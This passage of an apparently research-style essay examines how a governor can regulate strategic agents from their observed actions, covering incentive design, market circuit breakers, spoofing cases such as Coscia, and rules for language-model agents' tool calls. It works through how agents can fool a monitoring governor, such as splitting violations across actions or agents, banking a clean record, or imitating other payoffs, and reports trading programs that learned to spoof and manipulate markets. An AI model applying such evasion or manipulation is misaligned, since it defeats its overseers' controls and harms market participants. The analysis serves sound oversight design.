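*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) extends this approach to systems whose state changes over time, using random test payments that shrink as the estimates improve. In *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* (2024), the governor offers a payment for one action at a time and also has to learn how much each of the agent's actions benefits the governor.

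### Steering through agents that the governor controls

A governor that cannot pay agents may be able to influence them through other agents it controls. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (Brafman and Tennenholtz) describes a population whose members meet in random pairs and play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both get 2 if they cooperate and −5 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and its partner −10. The designer programs its own agents to cooperate, so a newcomer gets 8 more by defecting against one of them than by cooperating. To deter this, the designer programs some of its agents to recognise defectors and defect against them in return, which leaves the newcomer 7 worse off than if both had cooperated.

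The threat works if there are more than 8 punishers for every 7 ordinary cooperators. If a newcomer could meet 100 agents, 53 of them punishers, it would earn 2.05 on average by defecting, slightly more than by cooperating. With 54 punishers, it would earn 1.90, less than by cooperating. If newcomers are rational and know about the punishers, nobody defects and the punishers never have to act, just as the governor in the Stag Hunt rarely has to pay the promised 3.

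Brafman and Tennenholtz's designer uses the payoffs to calculate the harshest punishment and how many punishers to use. A governor that knew only which action hurts defectors could instead add punishers until defections stopped.

They also consider using a controlled agent to teach one that learns from its own rewards. Sometimes the teacher only has to keep playing an action that makes the desired response more rewarding. In other games teaching is hopeless, for example when the learner gets at least 5 from the wrong action and at most 3 from the right one, whatever the teacher does. The Prisoner's Dilemma lies in between. Defecting always gives the learner a higher reward in the current round, so the teacher has to make its later moves depend on what the learner does now.

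On roads, the equivalent is to control some of the cars. Bhaskar and colleagues show that on a series-parallel network, an authority needs at most one trial per road to find the smallest number of controlled cars that produces its target traffic pattern. On general networks, it needs exponentially many trials to learn the delays well enough to predict how drivers would respond to any routing of the controlled cars.

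Controlled cars have to take the routes that other drivers avoid, so the people in them can have longer journeys than everyone else. Suppose the authority controls half the cars in the simple Braess network and divides them between the two original routes. All the other drivers still use the link. Their journeys take 1.5 hours, while the controlled cars take 1.75, and the average falls from 2 hours to 1.625. The authority would have to control every car to bring the average down to 1.5 hours, which closing the link would also achieve.

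### Agents that hold out for more

Most of these methods work because agents respond to the current payment. A patient agent also considers how its response will affect later payments. Suppose the governor in the heating example raises its offer by 1 euro each evening until the tenant accepts, then pays the accepted amount for the rest of the year. If the tenant accepts 4 euros, they gain 0.30 euros an evening, or about 109 euros over the year. If they hold out until the offer reaches 8 euros, they gain 4.30 euros an evening, or about 1,539 euros over the year, and the governor concludes that a warm evening is worth between 7 and 8 euros to them, about twice the true figure.

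The no-regret assumption does not rule this out. Regret compares the tenant's choices with a single fixed action under the same offers. Leaving the heating off from the first evening would have earned the tenant only 2.10 more over the year, which is a very small regret. The long tests in Yorulmaz and Başar's method protect against such bluffs, because an agent that turned down good offers for hundreds of rounds would accumulate more regret than the method allows. But an agent that expects to deal with the governor for years may accept that regret for the sake of later gains, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

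*Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (2023) considers an agent that always acts as if it had rewards other than its true ones. Its behaviour is consistent with the pretended rewards, so the governor cannot detect the deception and has to pay more than the true rewards would require. Economists call this excess an information rent. *Learning to Lead* (2025) looks for payment rules under which a patient agent with private information has no reason to misreport it to gain in later rounds.

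## Can agents exploit a governor that learns from their actions?

Even when a governor learns only from actions, an agent that knows how the governor uses the record of those actions can choose its own so that the governor restricts it less, or restricts another agent instead. An agent can also mislead a governor about what it wants by holding out for a higher payment, and Pernpeintner counted such manipulation as a reason to ignore preferences and learn only from actions.

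### Splitting up the harm

The counting algorithm repeatedly bans the action with the highest estimated cost until the remaining costs add up to less than a threshold. Suppose two agents each have four actions: *x*, *y*, *z* and doing nothing. Agent 1 plays *x*, which is harmless, 90 percent of the time and otherwise does nothing. Agent 2 plays *y*, which always breaks the rule, half the time and otherwise does nothing. The algorithm attributes to *x* every violation that happens while agent 1 is playing it, so the estimated cost is 0.45 for *x* and 0.50 for *y*. The governor bans *y*, and the violations stop.

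Now suppose *z* also breaks the rule and is just as useful to agent 2, which starts playing each of them a quarter of the time:

| Agent 2's behaviour | Cost of *x* | Cost of *y* | Cost of *z* | First ban | Remaining sum | Violations after the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays only *y* | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 | *y* | 0 | None |
| Splits between *y* and *z* | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | *x* | 0.05 | 50 percent of steps |

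With this many actions, the threshold from Pernpeintner's experiments is about 0.094, so the algorithm stops after banning *x*. Agent 1, which did no harm, now has no option but to do nothing, while agent 2 is unrestricted. If the two are competitors, agent 2 has also removed a rival at no loss to itself. By the same arithmetic, agent 2 could break the rule in 93 percent of steps and still avoid a ban.

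The advantage is temporary, because agent 1's record changes while it is forced to do nothing. If the governor watched 100 visits to this state before its first ban, agent 2 stays unrestricted for 11 more visits. The governor then also bans *y* or *z*, whichever agent 2 has used more, and agent 2 can switch to the other. The governor bans both after about 45 visits. If it watched 1,000 visits before its first ban, each stage takes about ten times as long.

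A governor that knows the transitions could treat *y* and *z* as one action because they have the same effect. Their combined score is 0.50, so it would ban them before *x*. But agents can also split the harm among themselves. Suppose one owner runs two agents that each play *y* 30 percent of the time, so at least one of them breaks the rule in 51 percent of steps. Agent 1's *x* then scores about 0.46 and each agent's *y* scores 0.30. The governor bans *x*, then bans one of the two agents from playing *y*, and stops with violations still at 30 percent. Grouping actions doesn't prevent this unless the governor knows that the two agents have the same owner.

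Picking bans at random, with odds proportional to their cost, is not much better. In the example with *y* and *z*, agent 2 would still keep at least one of them about 72 percent of the time.

The repaired algorithm stops both attacks because it finds that banning *x* achieves nothing and lifts the ban at the end. In both cases, all of Agent 2's violations were in the record, but the original algorithm added them up wrongly.

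### Building up a good record

Correct arithmetic doesn't help if an agent's past behaviour is a poor guide to its future behaviour. Suppose agent 1 always does nothing and agent 2 has behaved well on 1,000 visits to a state. With the same threshold of 0.094, agent 2 can break the rule on the next 104 visits before the governor bans *y*.

The ban soon ends because the governor keeps counting while it is in force, recording every visit on which agent 2 cannot play *y* as one on which it did not play *y*. After six such visits, the estimate is back below the threshold. In the long run, agent 2 breaks the rule on about 9 percent of visits, which is what the threshold allows, but it can save its violations for when they are most profitable or hurt its rivals most.

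The governor could exclude visits made during a ban from the count, but then the estimate would never change and the ban would be permanent. Giving recent observations more weight works better against long runs of violations. If each new observation makes up a tenth of the estimate, a single violation after a long clean record triggers a ban. But bans then last only about seven visits, so a persistent offender can break the rule on one visit in eight.

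A governor that learns by trial and error has a different weakness, because agents can make a rule look bad while the governor is testing it. For example, a council might close the link in Braess's network for a month to see whether journeys get faster. A company with a depot on the link could send its lorries back and forth along the other roads that month to slow traffic. It would spend some money on extra fuel, but if the council concluded that the closure had failed, it would reopen the link and the company could use it for years.

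Agents can also make a rule look better than it is. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) studies a learner that favours actions with high past rewards, plus a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Its opponent first rewards one action until the learner's average for it is high, then switches to behaviour that makes that action a bad choice. The paper identifies a class of games in which the opponent provably earns more this way than by committing to any fixed strategy against a rational player. A governor that learned like this could be exploited in the same way if agents behaved well under a lenient rule until the governor settled on it, then misbehaved.

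### Pretending to be a different agent

Most of the theory of deceiving a learner concerns Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before responding. A governor that announces its bans or charges is a leader. A leader that doesn't know the follower's payoffs can learn about them by trying different strategies and observing the responses. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) shows how a follower can exploit this by consistently responding as if it had different payoffs.

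In their example, a ranger protects two conservation areas but can patrol only one at a time. Black-market prices determine what a successful raid is worth to a poacher, and a failed raid always costs the poacher 1:

| Poacher | Successful raid on area 1 | Successful raid on area 2 | Ranger's best share of patrols in area 1 | Poacher's average result | Ranger's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
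| Type A | 3 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Type B | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

A ranger who assumes that poachers respond honestly can tell the types apart by how they react to different patrols. But if a type A poacher always reacts as type B would, the ranger settles on equal patrols. The poacher then earns 1 on average instead of 0, and the ranger's result falls from 1/2 to 0.

Gan and colleagues let the follower imitate only types on a known list. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) lets it imitate any payoffs. One of the paper's games can be read as a market. A trader earns 1 per day at the market or 0.1 per day elsewhere. The market's owner can take the whole 1 as a fee on some share of days, and the trader can't predict which days. An owner who knew the trader's alternative would charge the fee on 90 percent of days, leaving the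 trader just enough to keep coming. But if the trader behaves as though it could earn 0.99 elsewhere, the owner learns to charge on only 1 percent of days. The trader's average daily income rises from 0.1 to 0.99, while the owner's falls from 0.9 to 0.01. The less the trader could really earn elsewhere, the larger the factor by which the deception multiplies its income, and that factor has no upper limit.

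Birmpas and colleagues prove that the follower can steer the leader to any outcome that gives the leader at least her maximin value, the most she can guarantee herself however the follower responds. The follower can bring about the same outcomes whether the leader learns its payoffs or only records its responses, so a governor does not protect itself by declining to infer preferences.

The maximin value also limits the damage deception can do. In the smart home, the worst-case rule guarantees that a house in a safe state stays in one, so a governor that can calculate this rule can avoid violations no matter what agents pretend. Deception can still affect any gains beyond this guarantee, such as lower charges or fewer bans.

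### Hiding what an agent wants

An agent may also want to hide its goals from an observer without faking any particular other goals. Research on this comes mostly from radar engineering, where a hostile target may try to work out what a radar is optimising. The target tests which utilities are consistent with the radar's responses. The true utility normally passes by a comfortable margin, so the target can estimate it confidently.

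*How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2021) describes how to change the responses so that the true utility only just passes. The true utility is then at the edge of the set of possible utilities, so the target has no particular reason to choose it. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), the agent sets a number η between 0 and 1 that controls how much it hides. If the true utility would pass by a margin of 10 and η is 0.8, the altered responses reduce the margin to at most 2. *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) applies the same idea to an agent that wants to hide its budget limits. The agent deliberately exceeds them by the smallest amount that achieves the chosen level of masking.

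Masking is less of a threat to a governor that only counts actions. The altered responses are still actions with real effects, and if the agent keeps responding this way, the governor can predict it as well as before. An agent can fool such a governor only by changing its behavior after the governor has drawn conclusions from its earlier actions.

### What deception costs the deceiver

The radar has to accept worse performance in return for secrecy, and the loss grows with the amount of masking. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) measures this trade-off for an agent, the follower, that deals with the same leader many times. The leader uses noisy observations of the follower's actions to estimate a hidden number that describes the follower, and sets incentives based on that estimate. To push the estimate in the direction it wants,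 the follower has to depart from its best immediate response, and the resulting loss grows with the square of the departure.

Doubling a departure therefore quadruples the agent's loss. But an agent loses very little from a small departure, which can still shift the estimate in proportion to its size, so the agent tends to benefit from at least a little deception.

Güçlü and colleagues give the follower a total budget *C* for these costs over *T* rounds. In the worst case, the leader's total loss compared with knowing the hidden number grows in proportion to

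$$\max\{\log T,\ \min\{C, T\}\}$$

Without manipulation, the total loss grows only with the logarithm of *T*, so the average loss per round quickly approaches zero. If the follower's budget allows a fixed amount of deception in every round, the total loss grows in proportion to *T*, and the average no longer approaches zero. No method of estimating the number can prevent this as long as the leader keeps the same incentive formula. A simple running average achieves the best possible growth rate, and the leader can use it without knowing the follower's budget.

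Deception can even help the leader slightly. In one example, the leader's crude method produces estimates that average only 46 percent of the true value. The follower wants the estimate to be three times the true value, so a small manipulation raises the average to about 48 percent, and the leader's loss falls by about 0.3 percent. With a larger manipulation budget, the leader's loss is about 6 percent higher than without manipulation. The benefit depends on a flaw that a better estimator would not have.

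### Rules that ignore the record

The fixed rule for the smart home is immune to every attack in this section, because an agent gains nothing by shaping a record that the governor doesn't use.

Oesterle warns that strategic agents can exploit any static set of rules. The smart home's rule is an exception, but the warning applies to rules that use a rough substitute for the real objective. For example, if a platform suspends agents that send more than 100 requests an hour, an agent can send 100 every hour and never be suspended. *Institutional AI* (2026), which tests public rules for language-model agents in a simulated market, acknowledges that agents may game its fixed thresholds in this way.

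Economists have a more precise argument for ignoring the record. Suppose a buyer values a daily service at either 4 or 6 euros, with equal probability. A seller earns 4 euros a day with a fixed price of 4, but only 3 on average with a fixed price of 6. The seller might ask for 6 on the first day and drop to 4 if the buyer refuses. A buyer who values the service at 6 gains nothing by accepting, but gains 2 euros on every later day by refusing. Both kinds of buyer therefore refuse, and the seller loses a day's income without learning which kind the buyer is.

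No policy of changing prices beats the best fixed price against a patient, strategic buyer with a fixed valuation. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) call this general result the No Learning Theorem in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*. The theorem assumes the seller can commit to a policy in advance. Learning is even harder for a principal who cannot commit, because agents hold back output to avoid more demanding targets later. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

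Albert and colleagues show that pricing is an unusual case. In randomly generated Stackelberg games, the probability that a leader can profit from learning approaches 1 as the number of possible follower types grows, even if the follower is fully strategic. But the leader in these games knows what each type wants and how likely it is. They contrast this with earlier work in which the leader lacks those probabilities and seeks the best worst-case result. In that setting, a fixed policy does as well as any other. A governor that knows nothing about its agents' utilities is closer to that setting, which strengthens the case for fixed rules.

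### Slow reactions and patient agents

A governor that wants to learn anyway can make deception less attractive by reacting slowly. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, assume that an agent values a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now, where γ is between 0 and 1. If payoffs are at most 1 and the governor ignores each action for *D* rounds, everything the agent can gain by misleading it is worth at most

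$$\frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}$$

The agent will not give up more than this amount now, so its actions stay close to its true best responses. The table shows the delay that keeps this limit at 0.01, or 1 percent of the largest possible payoff:

| γ | Delay in rounds | Delay if each round is a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | About a week |
| 0.9 | 66 | About two months |
| 0.99 | 917 | Two and a half years |
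| 0.999 | 11,508 | More than 31 years |

Impatient agents are easier to govern because they care little about what they could gain later by misleading the governor now. Unlike a tourist who drives through a town once, a haulage firm that uses its roads every day has a reason to influence next month's tolls. Governing a firm that discounts the future at 5 percent a year and deals with the governor daily would require a delay of about 277 years. Firms also expect rules and markets to change, which makes them less patient than this calculation implies, but probably not enough to make the delay practical.

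Delay also slows learning. The simplest method runs *D* copies of a learning algorithm in turn, which can multiply the governor's total loss by *D*. Haghtalab and colleagues do better by processing observations in batches. In a game where a defender protects several targets from an attacker, the loss due to the attacker's patience is then added to the ordinary loss from learning instead of multiplying it. The governor's algorithm also has to tolerate slightly wrong responses, because agents may still bluff when they lose almost nothing by it.

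Slow reactions have a more serious drawback for a governor that wants to prevent forbidden states. A delay of 66 rounds removes most of an impatient agent's reason to hide harmful behaviour, but it also lets the agent continue that behaviour for 66 rounds before the governor responds. Delay therefore suits adjustments such as tolls, where a few bad weeks are tolerable, but a governor that cannot tolerate even one violation needs a rule that applies before there is evidence.

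### Policies that allow for lies

Gan and colleagues propose that the leader announce in advance how she will treat each apparent type, and choose these responses so that agents don't benefit from lying. In the conservation example, when the poacher looks like type B, the ranger still splits the patrols almost equally but patrols area 1 very slightly more often. A real type B poacher then raids area 2. A type A poacher would have to do the same to pass as type B, and would lose 1/3 on average, so it does better by behaving honestly. The ranger's average result over both types is 0.2475, compared with 0.25 if poachers never lied and 0 if the ranger ignored the possibility of lying.

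This defence requires a list of possible types, their payoffs and their probabilities, which the governor lacks. It can also be hard to compute. Gan and colleagues prove that with many types, even getting reasonably close to the best policy is NP-hard. The problem becomes tractable if the leader may choose at random among several responses to each apparent type and must make honesty every type's best choice. Calculating the follower's best lie is easier, and Birmpas and colleagues give an efficient method for it.

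The danger may be smaller in practice than these examples suggest. In Gan and colleagues' simulations of random games, a leader who believed every follower usually did almost as well as if they had all been honest, because some lies happened to help her. Her losses grew with the number of possible follower types, and were clearly larger when the followers came from two groups whose interests conflicted with hers to different degrees.

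## How do market supervisors act on orders and trades alone?

Stock exchanges already govern competing agents whose aims they cannot see. An exchange records every order, cancellation, trade and price, but not why a trader wants to buy or what else the trader owns. It can refuse an order before it takes effect, so some of its rules are restrictions that nobody can break. These restrictions usually depend only on prices. The laws against market manipulation are norms, and many of them depend on what a trader intended. Supervisors have to infer that intent from the orders and any other evidence they can get.

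Most of this section concerns limit orders, which are offers to buy or sell a number of shares at a stated price or better. They wait in a list called the order book until somebody accepts them or the trader cancels them.

### Price bands and trading halts

US exchanges keep the price of each share within "limit up-limit down" bands. As the Federal Register (2024) explains, the bands lie a fixed percentage above and below a reference price, which is the share's average trade price over the previous five minutes. For shares above $3, the percentage is generally 5 for large companies and 10 for the rest. In an example from the LULD Plan, the official website for the bands, a $25 share with a 5 percent band can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If its price falls sharply, the following happens:

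1. When the lowest price that any seller asks drops to $23.75, the share enters a "limit state".
2. If traders accept or cancel all the orders at that price within 15 seconds, normal trading resumes.
3. Otherwise, the share's main exchange stops trading in it for five minutes, and can extend the pause by another five.

Like the worst-case rule for the smart home, this doesn't require predicting what traders will do. But the bands move with the price, so they limit how fast the price can fall but not how far. Suppose a share falls by 1 percent a minute and trades at a steady rate. The five-minute average lags about two and a half minutes behind, so the price is only about 2.5 percent below it and never reaches the 5 percent limit. After half an hour, the share has lost 26 percent and trading has never paused.

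A separate rule covers the whole US market and measures falls from a fixed level, the previous day's close. *What are Circuit Breakers*, by the broker Webull, lists the thresholds for the S&P 500 index of large companies. Before 15:25, a fall of 7 percent stops all trading for 15 minutes, and so does a fall of 13 percent. A fall of 20 percent at any time ends trading for the day.

### Whether halts calm the market

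The market-wide rule stopped US trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), the exchanges' trade association, studied detailed trading records from around these halts. It found that, on average, returns stabilised, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after trading resumed. According to a New York Stock Exchange report cited by the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, the market stayed near the 7 percent mark for most of the rest of the day on three of the four days. On 16 March, it later fell almost twice as far.

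This is encouraging but weak evidence. Nobody knows how prices would have moved without the halts, and a steep fall may end by itself. The WFE also represents the organisations that operate the halts.

The main argument against halts is that traders who fear being unable to sell during one may sell just before it, and so help to cause it. This is called the "magnet effect." The most striking example is from China in January 2016, when a new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent move and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent move. Within four trading days, the market hit both limits twice and lost more than 10 percent, and the authorities suspended the rule. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market for the day, so traders had a strong reason to sell at once. In the US, the first two thresholds are six points apart, and the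 second leads only to another short halt.

Studies of March 2020 disagree about whether a magnet effect occurred. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, by Dong, Chen and colleagues, examined nine halts in six countries and found that price movements accelerated considerably as prices neared the limit. The MIT Golub Center found the same acceleration in the US. But the WFE found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the US halts, which it considers inconsistent with a magnet effect.

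Acceleration alone is poor evidence of a magnet effect, because even a price that moves completely at random seems to accelerate towards a limit if one looks back from the moment it got there. On average, such a price is about twice as far from the limit four minutes before reaching it as one minute before, so it takes three minutes to cover the first half of that distance and only one to cover the second.

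Trading volume might help settle the question, since a rush to sell should increase it. Dong and colleagues found that volume fell before most of the halts. However, a magnet effect could also come from buyers withdrawing as a halt approaches, which would reduce volume and make prices fall faster.

A laboratory experiment avoids some of these problems because the researchers choose the rule. *An experimental study of circuit breakers* compared nine markets, each with a rule for closing the market, a rule for temporary halts, or neither. The possibility of a closure made participants trade earlier, as the magnet effect predicts. But neither rule changed how far prices differed from the asset's true value, or how much participants earned. With only nine markets, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on prices.

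A 2017 staff study of the bands for individual shares by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, found many limit states and pauses among smaller, less actively traded shares. The data suggested no reduction in "clearly erroneous" trades, which are trades at prices so obviously wrong that an exchange may cancel them. A rule can therefore prevent trades outside the bands without improving the market in other ways. The SEC still made the bands permanent (Federal Register, *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment*, 2019) and stopped doubling their width during the first 15 minutes of the day.

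### Orders that traders mean to cancel

Price bands don't stop manipulation that moves prices by only a cent or two. One common form is spoofing, in which a trader places orders they intend to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply or demand.

García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, shows why it can pay. The thesis measures how far the order book leans towards buyers or sellers:

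$$\omega = \frac{V_b - V_a}{V_b + V_a}$$

Here *V*_b is the number of shares that traders are offering to buy at the best available price, and *V*_a is the number they are offering to sell. Suppose both are 500, so ω is 0. A spoofer who wants to buy adds a fake order to sell 1,500 shares, and ω drops to −0.6. Other traders take this as a sign that the price will fall, and some hurry to sell to traders already offering to buy. Once the spoofer's real purchase goes through, the spoofer cancels the fake order. In Nasdaq data for Apple from April 2023, an order to buy at the best price had a 15 percent chance of trading within one second when the book was balanced, and a 22 percent chance when it leaned clearly towards sellers.

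Honest traders cancel orders all the time, so a ban on placing large orders and quickly cancelling them would catch honest traders too. In the balanced periods that García Arenas studied, there were 75 to 88 cancellations for every 100 new buy orders, depending on the share.

Much of this comes from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the difference between the two prices. Suppose a market maker offers to buy a share at $10.00 and sell it at $10.02, and somebody buys at $10.02. A moment later, bad news arrives. The market maker cancels its buy order, because otherwise somebody would sell it shares at a price that is now too high. The record shows a sale followed by a cancelled buy order, just as it would if the buy order had been fake.

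### Inferring intent in the Coscia case

US law defines spoofing in futures markets by the trader's intent. Congress outlawed it in 2010, defining it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Michael Coscia's conviction under this law shows how prosecutors can prove that intent. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction in *United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017) and described the evidence in detail.

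In one trade, Coscia's program offered to sell five copper contracts slightly above the market price. It then placed large buy orders at rising prices, which made demand look strong, until somebody bought the five contracts. Next it offered 184 contracts for sale to push the price down while it bought five back. The cycle took about two thirds of a second. Over ten weeks in 2011, Coscia repeated it tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million.

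A compliance director at one exchange compared the two kinds of order:

| | Large orders | Small orders |
|---|---|---|
| Number placed | 24,814 | 6,782 |
| Share that traded | 0.5 percent | About 52 percent |

Coscia's lawyers replied that high-speed traders cancel 98 percent of their orders anyway. This is a fair objection to relying on the 0.5 percent figure alone, since an honest trader's figure might be 2 percent. But it does not explain why his small orders were about 100 times as likely to trade as his large ones. The exchange's director testified that traders normally use orders of roughly one size, with one cancellation rate. The average order Coscia showed the market was also about 16 times as large as his average traded order, while the ratio for other traders was between 0.91 and 2.64.

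The prosecution also had evidence from outside the market. The programmer who wrote the software testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". The software cancelled the large orders after a fixed time, usually milliseconds, or as soon as the small order had traded completely. It also cancelled the large orders if they began to trade. When investigators asked why only the large orders had this safeguard, Coscia said that was just how the program worked. The jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

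*Seventh Circuit Upholds First Spoofing Conviction Against High-Frequency Trader*, by the law firm Shearman & Sterling, summarises how the court distinguished spoofing from honest trading. An honest trader plans to cancel an order if a later, independent event occurs, such as the bad news in the market maker's case, while a spoofer never wants the order to trade.

This makes intent easier to infer here than preferences were in earlier sections. The court needed to know one part of Coscia's policy, which was what he would do if somebody started to accept one of his large orders. It did not need to know what copper was worth to him or why he wanted money. Observers can sometimes learn this part of a trader's policy by watching enough orders, and Coscia's policy was also written down in a program.

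### Observable signals in European law

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), covers orders and trades that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, so supervisors need not rely only on evidence of a trader's state of mind. An annex lists signs of manipulation that supervisors must take into account, such as orders that make up a large share of trading volume and positions that a trader quickly reverses. The list is not exhaustive, and the signs do not necessarily amount to manipulation.

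A supervisor can calculate such signs from the record and use them to narrow the search. The signs are not enough to decide a case, because an honest pension fund selling a large holding may also account for much of a day's volume.

A later EU regulation describes particular practices, including spoofing. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation amending Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2026) revise these descriptions. Supervisors may now calculate the signs over periods longer or shorter than a day, which the Commission considers particularly relevant to algorithmic trading. This is sensible because a daily total would hide a cycle like Coscia's. The new description of spoofing is less helpful, because the list is meant to help supervisors recognise manipulation from the outside and the description now includes traders' intentions, which supervisors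 cannot see. It changes the orders that traders remove after the real trade from "the manipulative orders" to orders "with no intention to be executed".

### Algorithms that nobody told to manipulate

Intent becomes harder to find when a trading program works out its own strategy. *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (Rauterberg, 2025) describes simulations in which a program traded shares while holding a contract whose value depended on their average market price. The program's only goal was profit. It learned to trade heavily at a loss, because this moved the average price and the contract gained more than the trades lost. If such a contract covers a million shares, moving the average by one cent is worth $10,000, so the strategy is profitable when the trades lose less than that. Two separate training methods led to this kind of strategy.

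The other traders in the simulated market gained from the program's losing trades, so they had no reason to report it. The program harmed outsiders whose contracts depended on the same average price. A supervisor that waited for complaints from within the market, or measured only how well the traders there were doing, would have missed this harm.

García Arenas reaches a similar conclusion about spoofing by a different route. The thesis models a market maker's algorithm that can place ordinary orders but has no special action for manipulation. It derives conditions under which the most profitable strategy includes a large order on one side of the book, followed by an order on the other side, where the algorithm is trying to trade. Data for six Nasdaq shares, including Apple and Tesla, met these conditions whenever the algorithm's penalty for holding unsold stock lay in a certain range. The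 thesis predicts this behavior from a model and did not observe an algorithm learning it on Nasdaq. The model also assumes that other traders keep reacting to large orders in the usual way, even if many turn out to be fake.

The thesis also finds that the algorithm sometimes does better when its misleading order is filled, because it can then use the distorted book to reverse the trade quickly at a profit. Such an order distorts the market in the same way as a spoof, but the US definition of spoofing would probably not cover it, since the order is not placed with a plan to cancel it before execution.

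Other programs have learned to manipulate simulated markets, according to a review in *The Agentic Regulator* (2025). One trading program whose only task was to maximise profit discovered spoofing when it could place and cancel limit orders. Another learned to disguise its spoofing as market making.

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested how much data such learning takes. In their simulated market, a trade 20 times as large moves the price only about 1.35 times as far. A trader can therefore push the price up with many small purchases, then sell everything in a few large trades that push it down much less. They trained a program on 500 rounds of trading without telling it how trades affect prices. They compared it with a method that knew the correct formula but had to estimate its parameters from 500 or 5,000 orders.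 The table shows average profit in units of 0.0001:

| Random price movement per step | Learning program | Formula, 500 orders | Formula, 5,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 11 (could be chance) | −5,942 | −4,082 |
| 0.0030 | 5 | −2,562 | 1 |
| 0.0020 | 5 | −1,071 | 13 |

The learning program made a small but statistically significant profit in the two calmer markets. With 500 orders, the method that was given the formula lost heavily because its estimates were poor.

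This result has two limitations. First, no method reliably made money in the top row, which is the realistic one because Tsaknaki and colleagues derived its figure from Microsoft's share price. Second, the program's reward differed from its profit. At each step, the reward counted money spent on shares as a gain, which encouraged the program to buy first and sell at the end. When the researchers reversed the reward's sign, the program sold first instead. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than Rauterberg's that a program will discover manipulation when its only goal is to make money.

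Even so, the simulations together pose a serious problem for rules about intent. A developer who asks a program to maximise profit may not want it to manipulate the market, and it is unclear what it would mean for the program to intend manipulation. The FAIRR Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in December 2023, would remove the need to prove intent when somebody uses AI to trade. The user would be liable for the program's violations unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Rauterberg supports a broader move towards rules based directly on market quality rather than intent.

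Some such rules would change what traders can gain. García Arenas finds that manipulation is profitable in fewer circumstances when the gap between the best buying and selling prices is narrower, so an exchange might reduce manipulation by allowing smaller price steps. An exchange could also require every order to stay open for a minimum time, so that fake orders would risk being filled. But that would hurt honest market makers who need to cancel orders when bad news arrives.

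### Known identities and evidence from outside the market

Unlike Pernpeintner's governor, market supervisors can find out who is behind an account and can demand documents and testimony after the event. Both powers matter because a manipulator can divide a scheme so that no single record reveals it. In a complaint against the trader Mingran Wang, the SEC (2026) alleges that he placed thousands of fake orders through one brokerage firm and made his real trades through another. Each firm would have seen only half of the pattern. The SEC could combine the halves, and it also had Wang's admission to investigators that he had tried to "walk the price up".

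But traders can fake their identities. In another complaint, the SEC (2026) alleges that after brokers discovered a trader named Patel manipulating prices and closed his accounts, he continued through accounts in the names of a friend and an estranged relative. A supervisor can ban an account immediately, but it can keep out the person behind it only as long as it can recognise them.

Investigations are also slow. Coscia was indicted in 2014 for trading he did in 2011, and his appeal ended in 2017. Wang's alleged scheme ran for at least three years, and the SEC filed its complaint more than a year after that. Exchanges therefore use automatic restrictions for dangers that develop in seconds, and leave conduct that takes judgement to assess to investigators, who may take years.

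The threat of punishment assumes only that traders would rather keep their money and stay out of prison, which is a modest assumption about what they want. When a learning algorithm does the trading, the threat has to deter the people who deploy it. Investigators can demand the program's reward function and test results, which may show that its owner knew it was manipulating prices or never checked, even if nobody intended the manipulation.

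## Does governing by observed behaviour work on AI agents?

Language-model agents fit the governor's problem closely. On a shared platform they act for different owners, whose instructions the platform usually cannot read. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gives the examples of patients' agents competing for appointments at one clinic and researchers' agents drawing on one computing budget. Even the companies that make the models can't reliably predict what an agent will pursue, because a small change to its prompt can change its behaviour. But these agents act only through messages and tool calls, which are requests for other software to do something, such as sending a file or placing an order. A platform that receives these requests can record them all and refuse any of them.

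### Rules over tool calls and messages

Each agent in the smart home has six actions, so the governor can list the ones it allows. A tool call also has contents, such as a recipient and an amount, so the number of possible calls is practically unlimited and the governor has to write conditions instead. For example, an agent may pay an invoice only if it is under 500 euros and somebody has already approved it.

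*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) introduces a language for such rules, which can depend on the order of tool calls and the state of the tools. It enforces them as the model writes each call, so the model produces only calls that comply. This requires control over how the model generates text. A platform that receives calls from other people's agents lacks that control, so it can apply the same rules only by refusing calls that break them.

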